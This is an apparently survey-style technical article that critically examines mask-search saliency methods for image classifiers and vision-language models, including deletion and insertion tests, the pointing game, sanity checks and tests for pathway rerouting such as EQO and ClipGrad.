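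Retraining introduces another difficulty, because the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a heatmap follows the outline of a giraffe exactly, deleting the region leaves a giraffe-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Rong and colleagues developed ROAD to address this. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect, and it needs no retraining.

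For example, if a row of pixels has the values 0.2, missing, missing and 0.8, averaging fills the gap with 0.4 and 0.6. This restores a smooth change from dark to light almost perfectly, so the deletion removes almost nothing, but it erases a thin black stripe. ROAD therefore tests the removal of fine detail better than the removal of smooth areas. It also works differently for one large block than for scattered pixels, because interpolation fills the block with a featureless smear that may be just as unfamiliar to the classifier as blur.

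A generative network can fill the removed region with more realistic content. FIDO, a 2019 mask search by Chang, Creager and colleagues, does this while searching for the region, which produces the plausible edits that Fong and Vedaldi had wanted but could not make. If the search removes a ball from a lawn, the generator can fill the gap with grass. But if it removes a dog's face and leaves the body, a good generator may well fill in another dog's face, and the class score then stays high even though the classifier may depend on the face. The result also depends on the generator's training, and a generator trained on everyday photographs may fill gaps in medical scans poorly.

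Blanking a region tests how the classifier responds when the region is missing, while realistic infilling tests how it responds when the region contains something typical of its surroundings. Neither measures the region's importance independently of what replaces it.

### When the ranking changed on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters outside ImageNet. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and scored heatmaps on 116 test samples. They replaced patches with an extreme black, an extreme white or the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which excludes the selected patches from the transformer's computation. The table gives deletion scores for some of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across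 layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first when the replacement is black, Grad-CAM ranks first when it is white or the darkest value, and the two tie with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. That conclusion is too strong for the top two methods, whose average scores never differ by more than 0.010 and whose 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. Because both averages use the same scans, a scan-by-scan comparison could detect a smaller difference, but the table doesn't include one.

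The test with black patches barely distinguishes a good heatmap from a useless one. A random ranking scores 0.355, within 0.009 of the best method and slightly better than HiResCAM. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The black value lies far outside the range of the scans, and it probably disrupts the classifier so badly that it hardly matters which patches are replaced first.

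Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled choice. It avoids inventing pixel values, but it works only on transformers and only for whole patches. A network trained on complete scans may also still behave oddly when most patches are missing. The study's classifier was right only 57% of the time, and none of the heatmaps came from mask optimisation, so the results show that a replacement can ruin a test, but not how well I-GOS or iGOS++ would do.

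### The pointing game

The pointing game scores a heatmap without editing the image. People draw a box around each object, and the heatmap scores a hit if its highest pixel falls inside the box for the class. The final score is the share of hits, averaged over the classes. Qi and colleagues ran this test on VGG16 networks, using 2,000 photographs from each of two datasets, MSCOCO and VOC07. RISE scored highest, with 50.71% on MSCOCO and 87.33% on VOC07. The second-highest scores were 49.62% and 85.81%, and the lowest were 37.10% and 75.50%. Qi and colleagues report that I-GOS beat every method except RISE.

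The pointing game ranks the methods very differently from the deletion test, where RISE did worse than integrated gradients and all three mask searches at 224 by 224. One reason is that the pointing game uses only the heatmap's highest pixel, so a diffuse heatmap that peaks in the right place scores a full hit however much background it covers.

Qi and colleagues object that the pointing game measures agreement with people rather than with the classifier, as do Khorram and colleagues. If a network recognises polar bears by the snow, an accurate heatmap highlights the snow and misses the box, while one that wrongly highlights the bear scores a hit. Khorram and colleagues add that a heatmap must find the object to score a hit even when the classifier has misidentified it. They point to Excitation Backprop, a method that passes a signal backwards through the network, which does very well at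 the pointing game but fails tests of whether heatmaps depend on the trained model. It also had the worst deletion score at every resolution in the VGG19 comparison by Qi and colleagues.

The objection is sound, even though it dismisses a test that I-GOS did not win. It also applies to comparisons with full outlines. Schinagl and colleagues report an overlap of 0.667 on ViT-B/32 between AHA's heatmaps and object outlines drawn by people, and treat this as evidence that the heatmaps are not a by-product of optimising the two scores. But AHA builds its heatmaps from the features of DINOv3, a large pre-trained vision network that could find the objects without the classifier. Location is a good test only when researchers know in advance what the classifier relies on, as in the benchmark with planted backdoors, where a small patch they chose triggers the prediction.

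## What have these searches revealed about particular models?

Except in benchmarks with planted backdoors, nobody knows in advance what a classifier relies on. A mask search can suggest a hypothesis, which people can test by editing images or changing the training data. The most detailed example is a classifier for chest X-rays.

### A printed letter on chest X-rays

COVID-Net classifies X-rays as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. Khorram and colleagues trained it on COVIDx, a public collection with 13,786 training images and 1,572 validation images, then ran iGOS++ on the trained model with masks of 32 by 32 cells. Occasionally, the mask marked a letter "R" printed on the X-ray, which is unrelated to the disease. Grad-CAM's heatmap had only 8 by 8 cells, too coarse to pinpoint the letter.

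For one COVID-19 patient, the network classified a blurred copy of the X-ray as COVID-19 with 43% confidence after the highest-ranked 6% of pixels, mostly the letter, were restored. A probability of 43% can be the highest of three, but it is far from certainty. Conversely, blurring a small share of the highest-ranked pixels in the original X-ray, such as 12%, changed the classification from COVID-19 to another class.

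iGOS++ selects pixels for exactly these two effects, so a test that doesn't use the mask is more convincing. Khorram and colleagues took a few X-rays of COVID-19 and pneumonia patients and blurred them heavily, and the network called all of them normal. They then restored only the boxes where a separate program had detected text. The network now answered COVID-19 every time, even for the pneumonia patients. The text boxes were the only change, so they must have caused the new answers. However, a sharp letter on a blurred chest is an off-distribution image, and the network might respond to any sharp detail. Restoring a box of the same size from another part of the X-ray would settle that.

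Khorram and colleagues next removed the detected text from the training and validation images, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and retrained the classifier.

| Images | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.19 | 95.75 | 91.85 | 93.81 |
| Text removed | 95.93 | 95.70 | 94.49 | 95.08 |

Recall is the share of actual cases the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are right. The F1 score combines the two. The paper's abstract says both precision and recall improved significantly, but precision actually fell very slightly.

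The higher recall fits the idea that the letters had been misleading the network, but doesn't confirm it, because the second row changes both the network and the test images. The old network might have improved just as much on the cleaned images without retraining. Testing each network on both sets of images would separate the two effects. The gain is also small enough that chance could matter. If the validation set had 100 COVID-19 images, 2.64 percentage points would be fewer than three images, and two training runs on identical data can easily differ by that much.

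The retraining shows that the classifier can do at least as well on this collection without readable text, but not that it now relies on the lungs. X-rays from different hospitals may differ in contrast or framing, and a network could use those differences in place of the letters. It could also use any smears left by the cleaning, which may mark the same images that the text did. A test on X-rays from a hospital outside the collection would be much more informative, because such shortcuts would probably stop working there.

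### The spoon, the jar and the animals' eyes

When Fong and Vedaldi tested GoogLeNet on a photograph of chocolate sauce, their deletion mask marked a spoon, although they had expected the jar full of sauce to matter more. They checked this by blurring a box around each object by hand. Blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did.

"Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" suggests that ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images examined. The hand edits are good evidence about this one photograph, but the explanation remains a guess without a count of spoons and jars. Testing GoogLeNet on a clean spoon would also help, since a box around a spoon may include some of the sauce.

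Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the masks seemed to highlight animals' faces more than feet. To test this, they used 3,558 ImageNet photographs from 76 animal classes, in which other researchers had marked the positions of visible eyes and feet. They averaged the mask over a 5-by-5-pixel window around each marked point. A lower average means that the search deleted more of the image there.

In all 76 classes, the average value was lower at the eyes than at the feet, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. So GoogLeNet's score for "tiger" seems to depend much more on the head than on the feet, while its score for "bison" seems to depend on both almost equally.

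A pattern that holds in all 76 classes is very unlikely to be an accident, but it may have more than one cause. The search starts from a circle in the middle of the image, which could favour the eyes because an animal's feet are usually near the bottom edge. Starting from an undeleted image would remove this bias. Each cell of the original mask is 8 pixels wide, so the masks are too smooth to separate an eye from the rest of the face. The result therefore supports a claim about heads rather than eyes specifically.

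### Do larger models need fewer pixels?

Researchers can compare models by running the same kind of search on the same photographs. Kelly and colleagues did this with ReX for 15 classifiers from five families, using 1,000 ImageNet images. Each set of pixels had to keep the model's top label when the other pixels were replaced with 0. The accuracies below come from the 500 images with known labels.

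| Family | Average share of the image needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to need smaller sets of pixels. EVA Giant, with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average, while the much smaller Inception models needed about a quarter. The trend also holds within the ConvNeXt V2 and EVA families, but not within ViT, where ViT Large needed 9.9% and the two larger ViT Huge models needed 10.3% and 15.6%.

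Kelly and colleagues suggest that the tiny sets may be a sign of overfitting, but they also treat set size as a measure of how well a model copes with unusual images. The second explanation seems at least as likely. EVA and ConvNeXt V2 were pre-trained on images with large parts hidden, so a mostly blank picture is closer to their training data than to an Inception network's. The experiment can't show whether EVA Giant needs less evidence or is less affected by missing pixels.

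The chosen pixels also differed between models. Kelly and colleagues measured this with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. When they compared the best model from each family, they found the highest average coefficient, 0.304, between ConvNeXt and ViT Large, and the lowest, 0.141, between EVA Giant and an Inception model.

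Some of this difference comes from the sizes of the sets. If one set covers 5.4% of an image and another covers 23%, the coefficient can't exceed about 0.38 even if the larger set contains the whole of the smaller one. But EVA Giant and ConvNeXt have sets of similar size and still scored only 0.287, so location must differ too. The two models still may not need different evidence, because a photograph often has several sufficient regions and ReX reported only the one it ranked highest for each model. A better test would give each model the pixels from the other's set and check whether it still predicts the same label.

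The study also found that, after allowing for differences between the models, wrong answers needed about 2.6 percentage points more of the image than right ones. Kelly and colleagues propose treating a large set as a warning that the answer may be wrong. For EVA Giant, though, the averages were 5.2% for right answers and 6.5% for wrong ones, which are probably too close to help much with a single image.

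### Combining many parts or relying on alternatives

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) describes two ways a model can cope with a partly hidden object. In compositional behaviour, the model adds up evidence from many parts, so losing one part lowers its confidence only a little. In disjunctive behaviour, the model can recognise the object from any of several small groups of parts, so it can still use another group when one is hidden.

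To tell them apart, they ran the beam search used to build structured attention graphs on 5,000 ImageNet images, with the same grid and 90% threshold, and a blurred baseline. They then removed patches one at a time from each sufficient set and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the original probability. A compositional model should have many of these smaller sets. The table shows averages per image for some of the networks. The sufficient sets may overlap.

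| Network | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, taught by a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

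The ordinary transformers look compositional, while the ResNets look disjunctive. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, has features of both, with many small sufficient sets and thousands of smaller sets that still work fairly well. A transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network behaves much more like its teacher.

Part of the gap in the last column arises because larger sets have more subsets. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of six has 62. But set size can't easily explain the difference between ConvNeXt-T and ResNet50-C2, because their sets are about the same size and ConvNeXt-T has more than nine times as many smaller sets that work.

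The most convincing result comes from changing one part of a network at a time. Jiang and colleagues first reduced the area that each layer of ConvNeXt-T combines, which lowered the last count from 5,360 to 3,090. They then replaced layer normalisation, which rescales all channels together, with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. The count fell to 673, although the number and size of the sufficient sets barely changed. In Swin-T, the same two changes lowered the count from 7,268 to 4,276 and then to 943. The normalisation method therefore had a larger effect than the choice between convolution and attention, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that with batch normalisation a few very active channels can dominate the decision.

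They warn that these are only averages. Any of the networks may behave either way on a particular image. They also leave open which behaviour is better.

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the ordinary transformers needed 15 to 18% of the grid and the newer ResNets about 12 to 13%, but in the ReX study, the ResNets needed more of the image than two of the three ViT models. The two studies used different networks, replacements and tests of sufficiency, so neither safely supports the general conclusion that transformers need more evidence than convolutional networks.

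To test whether the networks use the same parts of an image, Jiang and colleagues also made iGOS++ heatmaps for one network and computed their insertion scores on another. Heatmaps from older convolutional networks scored well on every type of model, but heatmaps from ConvNeXt models scored much less well on the older networks. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use a smaller range of features, most of which the newer ones also use.

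A network may score poorly on another network's heatmap simply because it copes badly with missing regions, even if both use the same features. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy with half of each image removed at random, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. They adjusted the scores for each network's confidence on whole and fully blurred images, but this doesn't correct for how each network handles partly blurred ones.

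### Which words of an answer depend on the picture?

Vision-language models answer questions about a picture in free text, which they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They therefore have no single class score for a mask search to use. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) extended iGOS++ to these models by scoring only the tokens that depend on the picture.

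When they asked the model LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, it named Leonardo da Vinci. With the picture fully blurred, it named Vincent Van Gogh. But most tokens in the first answer, such as "was" and "by", were about as probable with the blurred picture as with the real one, because the model could predict them from the words before. The same was true of the later parts of the painter's name. To find the tokens that matter, Xing and colleagues give the model its original answer again with a blurred picture and compute, for each token a(t),

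LLR(t) = log p(a(t) | picture) − log p(a(t) | blurred picture)

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the earlier tokens. If blurring lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the result is about 2.1. If it lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95, the result is only 0.04. They keep the tokens above a threshold and leave out the first one, which mainly determines how the sentence is built. The score f is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens they keep.

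The search then uses one mask in place of the two in iGOS++. With 0 marking the chosen region, it minimises

f(M) − f(1 − M) + λ₁ · Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · exp(−γt) · ‖1 − M‖₂ + λ₃ · BTV(M)

The deletion and insertion terms and the penalties for size and smoothness come from iGOS++, but f now scores the chosen tokens. The new λ₂ term is an extra size penalty that fades as the step number t grows. It simplifies the objective at the start, so the search is less likely to get stuck early.

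In tests on LLaVA-1.5, this new term helped on one of three sets of questions and made little difference on the other two. Two masks gave slightly better results than one on five of six measures, but took 19.1 seconds per image compared with 7.4, so the main advantage of a single mask is speed. The earlier finding that one mask did much worse on ResNet50 at 28 by 28 doesn't seem to hold for these models.

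### Where vision-language models look

Some answers from vision-language models hardly depend on the picture. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that a common vision network confuses, blurring the picture lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in a quarter of cases. Xing and colleagues removed such questions before studying the masks, because a mask can't find an important region if the picture doesn't affect the answer. They kept between 34 and 47% of the questions in each of three datasets, so their findings apply only to questions for which the models clearly used the image.

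The masks differed according to how a model processes images. LLaVA-OneVision, which receives the image at several resolutions, tended to depend on small details. Cambrian, which combines four vision networks, tended to depend on broader areas. Language model size seemed to matter much less. Its effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), whereas the effect of the vision design was (p = 0.0008).

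The second result doesn't rule out an effect, because failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. The three sizes of Cambrian also use language models from three different families, so the effect of size can't be separated from other differences between them. The published comparison across sizes consists of deletion and insertion scores, which can be equal for two models that depend on different regions. The evidence that the regions themselves stay similar comes from example pictures.

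For 100 random questions, Xing and colleagues also judged by eye whether the masks fell on sensible regions. On questions about the whole scene, the models were usually right and the regions made sense. On spatial and reasoning questions, the models often answered wrongly even when the mask covered the relevant objects. LLaVA-OneVision wrongly called a flower yellow, and its mask helped to explain the mistake because it covered the flower's centre but missed the petals.

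For some correct answers, especially to counting questions, the mask highlighted irrelevant regions. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model. They may well be right, but such a mask could also be adversarial or the result of a failed search. Editing the picture by hand, as with the spoon and the jar, would help rule out those explanations.

They also compared the masks with maps of where people look when they answer questions about pictures. The overlap was about 1%, and the rank correlation was about −0.2. Small masks limit how much overlap is possible, but the negative correlation suggests a real mismatch with human attention. As with the pointing game, that mismatch doesn't mean the masks are wrong.

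### Later methods for longer answers

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, object to choosing tokens by comparing only the whole picture with the blurred one. As more of a picture becomes visible, a token's probability can rise and then fall back, for example from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.5. This comparison then gives 0, although the picture clearly affects the token. Their method, EAGLE, instead adds up how far the probability rises above its lowest value along the way.

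EAGLE doesn't use gradients. It divides the image into irregular segments and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the segment that most improves two sums. The first sums the token probabilities when only the chosen segments are visible, and the second sums the drop in those probabilities when the chosen segments are removed. Ranking N segments takes N(N + 1)/2 runs of the model, or 2,080 for 64 segments.

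EAGLE beat the method of Xing and colleagues on both insertion and deletion across all four models and both datasets tested. For captions by the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, EAGLE scored 0.701 on insertion, compared with 0.560, and 0.460 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.507. Part of this lead arises because EAGLE's objective adds up almost exactly the quantities that these two scores measure. EAGLE needed much less memory but took about 5 to 20 times as long. For those captions, it took 436 seconds per image, compared with 63.

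The number of model runs a search needs has become a central concern in work from 2026. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, which compares against iGOS++, examines whether a search can find a small set of visual evidence with an acceptable number of runs. The problem is worse for models that write out long reasoning. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) points out that these models can produce thousands of tokens, too many to explain one by one while a user waits. It replaces repeated masking with a quick estimate from attention values the model has already computed.

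A mask over the picture also can't explain every token in a long answer. If a model has already written that a sign is red, a later token may depend on that sentence and no longer on the image. Xing and colleagues hold the earlier tokens fixed while they mask the picture, so their search would find no region for such a token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) addresses this in its tests on Qwen3-VL-8B by ranking parts of the picture and the text together, as well as parts of the picture alone, and then removing the highest-ranked parts first.

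## Do the highlighted regions show how the model reasons?

A mask search measures how the class score responds to edited images. When the mask marks a printed letter on a chest X-ray, the search hasn't directly measured whether the classifier recognises COVID-19 by that letter. People read three different claims into such a result.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The class score changes when this baseline replaces the region. | A run of the classifier on the edited image |
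| The classifier uses the region on the unaltered image. | The same effect with other replacements, and signs that the edited image produces its score through the same internal computation as the original |
| The region shows how the classifier reaches its decision. | Tests of which features in the region matter and how the network combines them |

A mask can support the claim about how the model scores an image with replaced pixels and still mislead us about how it scored the original. Suppose the class score is the larger of two internal units' activations, where one unit responds to fur and the other to a certain pattern of edges. On the original photograph, the fur unit is at 0.9 and the edge unit at 0.1. A preservation mask keeps one patch of the animal, and the patch's borders raise the edge unit to 0.9 while the fur unit drops to 0.2. The score is 0.9 both times, so the patch counts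 as sufficient, even though the second score comes from the edge unit, which had no influence on the original decision.

### Randomising the network

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output layer down to the input, and recomputed the heatmap after each stage. In the label test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

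Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. In the weight test, guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even after every layer had been randomised. This agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the signs of the heatmap's values are counted. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The rank correlation between the signed heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. This happens because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which doesn't depend on the weights. With a black baseline,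 a handwritten digit on a black background therefore appears even in the heatmap of a network with random weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output closely resembled several of the heatmaps. So the fact that a heatmap traces the object neatly is no evidence that the heatmap describes the classifier.

A heatmap that fails the weight test can't explain what the network learned, because it ignores the weights. Passing the test means much less, since even pure noise would pass if it depended on the weights. An adversarial mask would probably pass too, because it exploits the weights of one particular network.

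Mask searches pass the weight test. Fong and colleagues randomised VGG16 layer by layer and searched for extremal perturbations with the version that combines preservation and deletion. The masks in their example pictures changed greatly. iGOS++ also passes, but Khorram and colleagues explain that randomising even one layer brings the class score close to zero, so the search returns the mask it started with, with values of about 1 everywhere.

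The method passes this test only because the search had almost no score to reduce. If a random network spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, each class gets 0.001. Removing a region can then lower the probability by at most 0.001, while any region adds to the size penalty. The insertion terms don't help much either, because the gradient of a probability this close to zero is tiny. The mask therefore stays blank, which makes it differ from the trained network's mask. A harder version of the test would choose a class to which the damaged network still gives a high score. The label test comes closer to this, because a network that has memorised shuffled labels can still give confident answers. The iGOS++ masks also differed between the two networks in that test.

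### Tests with a known answer

Randomisation shows whether a heatmap changes, but not whether the original heatmap was right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tests this with artificial tasks in which it is known which object the network should use. Each image contains more than one object, for example a digit and a geometric shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape. If the two objects vary independently, the shape gives no information about the digit, so a network that names digits accurately must be using the digit. The correct heatmaps for the two networks therefore mark different parts of the same image.

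Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed: their heatmaps marked the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that the result of a weight test depends on the images used, and that these tests give no reason to prefer either method. The images probably matter because the outline of a single object dominates the heatmap before and after randomisation, whereas an image with two objects makes the difference visible. This doesn't undermine the evidence against guided backpropagation from Nie and colleagues, who compared classes within one trained network.

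Planted backdoors narrow the correct answer down further, to a small patch that the researchers chose. These tests are good at catching methods that highlight the wrong region, and a mask search that failed one would be hard to defend. But a planted cue is usually compact and decisive, which suits a search for one small region. A method can find every planted patch and still do badly on ordinary photographs, which often contain several alternative regions or evidence spread over the whole object.

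### A high insertion score through a different route

Even a correctly placed mask may restore the class score in the wrong way, as in the example of the fur and edge units. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. To test whether a good insertion score rules it out, they built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), a search that maximises the insertion curve directly.

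EQO looks for five masks, which replace 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10% of the image. For each replaced share q, it minimises

−z(m) + β · |Σᵤ m(u) − (1 − q) · N|

where z(m) is the class logit on the edited image and N is the number of pixels. The second term keeps the mask at its intended size. The search starts with the smallest region and makes each later region contain the one before. The heatmap is the average of the five masks, so a pixel kept in all of them gets 1, and a pixel kept only in the largest gets 0.2. There is no smoothness penalty. At every step, the search uses a new random colour as the replacement, so it can't adapt to a single baseline.

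On ImageNet, EQO had an average insertion score of 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing methods tested. But its heatmaps were scattered specks. In a sample of 100, the largest connected piece held on average only 2.4% of the selected pixels.

EQO's specks get the best insertion scores, which is a problem for the I-GOS group's argument that the insertion score exposes adversarial masks. But EQO's deletion scores on ImageNet were the worst in the comparison, so someone who read both scores would have had a warning.

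Zhang and McMillan then ran the search on a completely black picture, targeting each ImageNet class in turn except the one the network already predicted. On five convolutional networks, EQO produced the target class in 92.8 to 100% of cases. The replacement in this test was not black, so the mask could draw a two-tone pattern, and everything the network recognised came from that pattern.

### Switching off the channels behind the original prediction

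The most direct test in the study looks inside the network. A channel is one of the feature maps in a layer, and the last block of VGG16 has 512 of them. On the unaltered photograph, Zhang and McMillan switch off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss lowers the class probability most, until the probability has at least halved. They keep these channels off, recompute the insertion score and divide it by the ordinary one:

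ρ = (insertion score with the channels off) / (ordinary insertion score)

By construction, the whole photograph keeps at most half its probability. If the partly restored images depend on the same channels, they should lose a similar share, so ρ should be at or somewhat below 0.5. On ImageNet, ρ was between 0.33 and 0.46 for every established method, but for EQO it was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 barely changed any method's scores, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the drop.

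ρ could also be high simply because EQO pushed the class score far above its value for the original photograph, even if much of the increase came from features that the classifier also used in the original. Suppose the original photograph gives the class a probability of 0.99 against one other class, a lead of about 4.6 in the logits, and switching off the channels removes that lead. If EQO raises the lead to 10, losing the same 4.6 still leaves a probability above 0.99.

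The activations help to separate these explanations. Zhang and McMillan measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the original and partly restored images, which compares their pattern and ignores their overall strength. On VGG16 it was 0.344 for EQO and 0.583 for extremal perturbations, so EQO changed the pattern as well as the strength. On ResNet50 the two values were closer, at 0.592 and 0.661. But low similarity alone isn't enough to identify rerouting. Integrated gradients had even lower values, 0.260 and 0.485, without a high ρ, probably because its scattered pixels restore so little of the picture.

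### The remedy: ClipGrad

To prevent rerouting, Zhang and McMillan filter the gradient at each layer as it passes back through the network. Their filter, ClipGrad, sets to zero any part of the gradient that would move a unit's activation further from its value on the original photograph. For example, if a unit's activation is 2 on the original and 1.5 on the edited image, the search may raise it, but once it passes 2, ClipGrad blocks any further increase. A looser version only stops the search from activating units that were inactive on the original.

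| Method | Insertion, VGG16 / ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 / ResNet50 | ρ, VGG16 / ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.563 | 0.102 / 0.139 | 0.388 / 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 / 0.480 | 0.103 / 0.125 | 0.357 / 0.382 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 / 0.516 | 0.130 / 0.149 | 0.368 / 0.408 |
| EQO | 0.729 / 0.849 | 0.185 / 0.207 | 0.793 / 0.822 |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 / 0.590 | 0.117 / 0.121 | 0.360 / 0.422 |
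| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 / 0.626 | 0.081 / 0.093 | 0.423 / 0.458 |

With either version, ρ falls to the level of the other methods, but the insertion scores remain higher than theirs. On black pictures, the strict version produced the requested class in at most 0.1% of cases. Most of EQO's advantage on insertion disappears, which suggests that the lost part came from patterns that moved the network away from its original state.

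The row for extremal perturbations is encouraging for mask optimisation in general. That method also searches for a mask that raises the class score, but it allows only smooth masks, and it depends on the original channels about as much as Grad-CAM and RISE do. Smoothness therefore seems to prevent the worst rerouting. The comparison doesn't include I-GOS or iGOS++, and I would expect problems with high-resolution masks if they were tested.

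The channel test also has limits. Another version of ClipGrad had an ordinary ρ of 0.424 on VGG16, yet produced the requested class on 95.2% of black pictures, so a normal ρ doesn't rule out invented patterns. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the test switches off image patches instead of channels. EQO scored 0.453 there, slightly below two established methods for transformers, but still failed the black-picture test 99.5% of the time. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that their measures rank methods but don't set a threshold for calling one faithful. Switching channels off can also put the network in a state it never reaches on real images.

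### Matching the activations as well as the label

Activation matching puts the internal computation into the objective of the search. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network on each image to produce a mask of zeros and ones. Its main term compares the activations φ on the original image x with those on the masked image m · x, layer by layer:

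Σₗ αₗ · ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(m · x)‖²

where αₗ is the weight of layer l. Other terms ask the masked image to reproduce the label and the full set of class probabilities, and penalise large, blurry or ragged masks. A final term requires the label to survive when random noise fills the rest of the image.

In tests on ResNet-18, the method kept about 5% of a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss dog breed, and about 2% of a photograph of an otter, mainly parts of its face and fur. When the network mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, the mask marked the decorative print on the seat, a plausible explanation for the mistake.

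In the fur example, activation matching would penalise the patch, because the fur unit drops from 0.9 to 0.2 and the edge unit rises. But matching is only one of several terms in the objective. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), a longer paper on the method, reports that matching alone returns nearly the whole image. The whole image matches its own activations perfectly, so only the size penalty makes the region small, and it makes the match worse.

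For the Entlebucher, the network gave the breed a probability of 0.26 on the photograph and 0.53 on the masked version. The objective is meant to keep the probabilities the same, but the mask roughly doubled this one, so the masked image did not reproduce the original computation. The objective's weights also vary from picture to picture. In the published examples, the weight on the size penalty ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade, so the user partly decides how much mismatch is acceptable.

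Another weakness of matching is that it treats activations as important whether or not they affect the decision. If a unit responds to grass but has no influence on the class, leaving out the grass still counts as a mismatch, while a small error in a unit that determines the class may add little to the mismatch. Switching units off, as in the channel test, measures their influence directly. Activation matching therefore reduces the difference between the edited and the original image but does not remove it, and the evidence for it is mainly example pictures.

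In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a mask generator and a ResNet-18 classifier together on masked and unmasked images, with a penalty when the network's summaries of the two differ. They argue that masks made for an already trained classifier support weaker causal claims. When the classifier makes its decision from the masked image, the mask limits which pixels it receives. But the generator receives the whole image, and it could learn to signal the class through the shape of the mask. The approach also can't explain a classifier that is already in use, because it trains a new one.

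### Confident predictions from pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that a scattered mask, so far treated here as a sign of failure, can accurately show what the model depends on. They looked for small sets of pixels that keep the class probability above a threshold when all other pixels are replaced with the average pixel value. For CIFAR-10, they removed one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the probability least. For ImageNet, they used gradients to remove many pixels at once. They did not include a smoothness penalty because they did not want to push the results towards what people expect to see.

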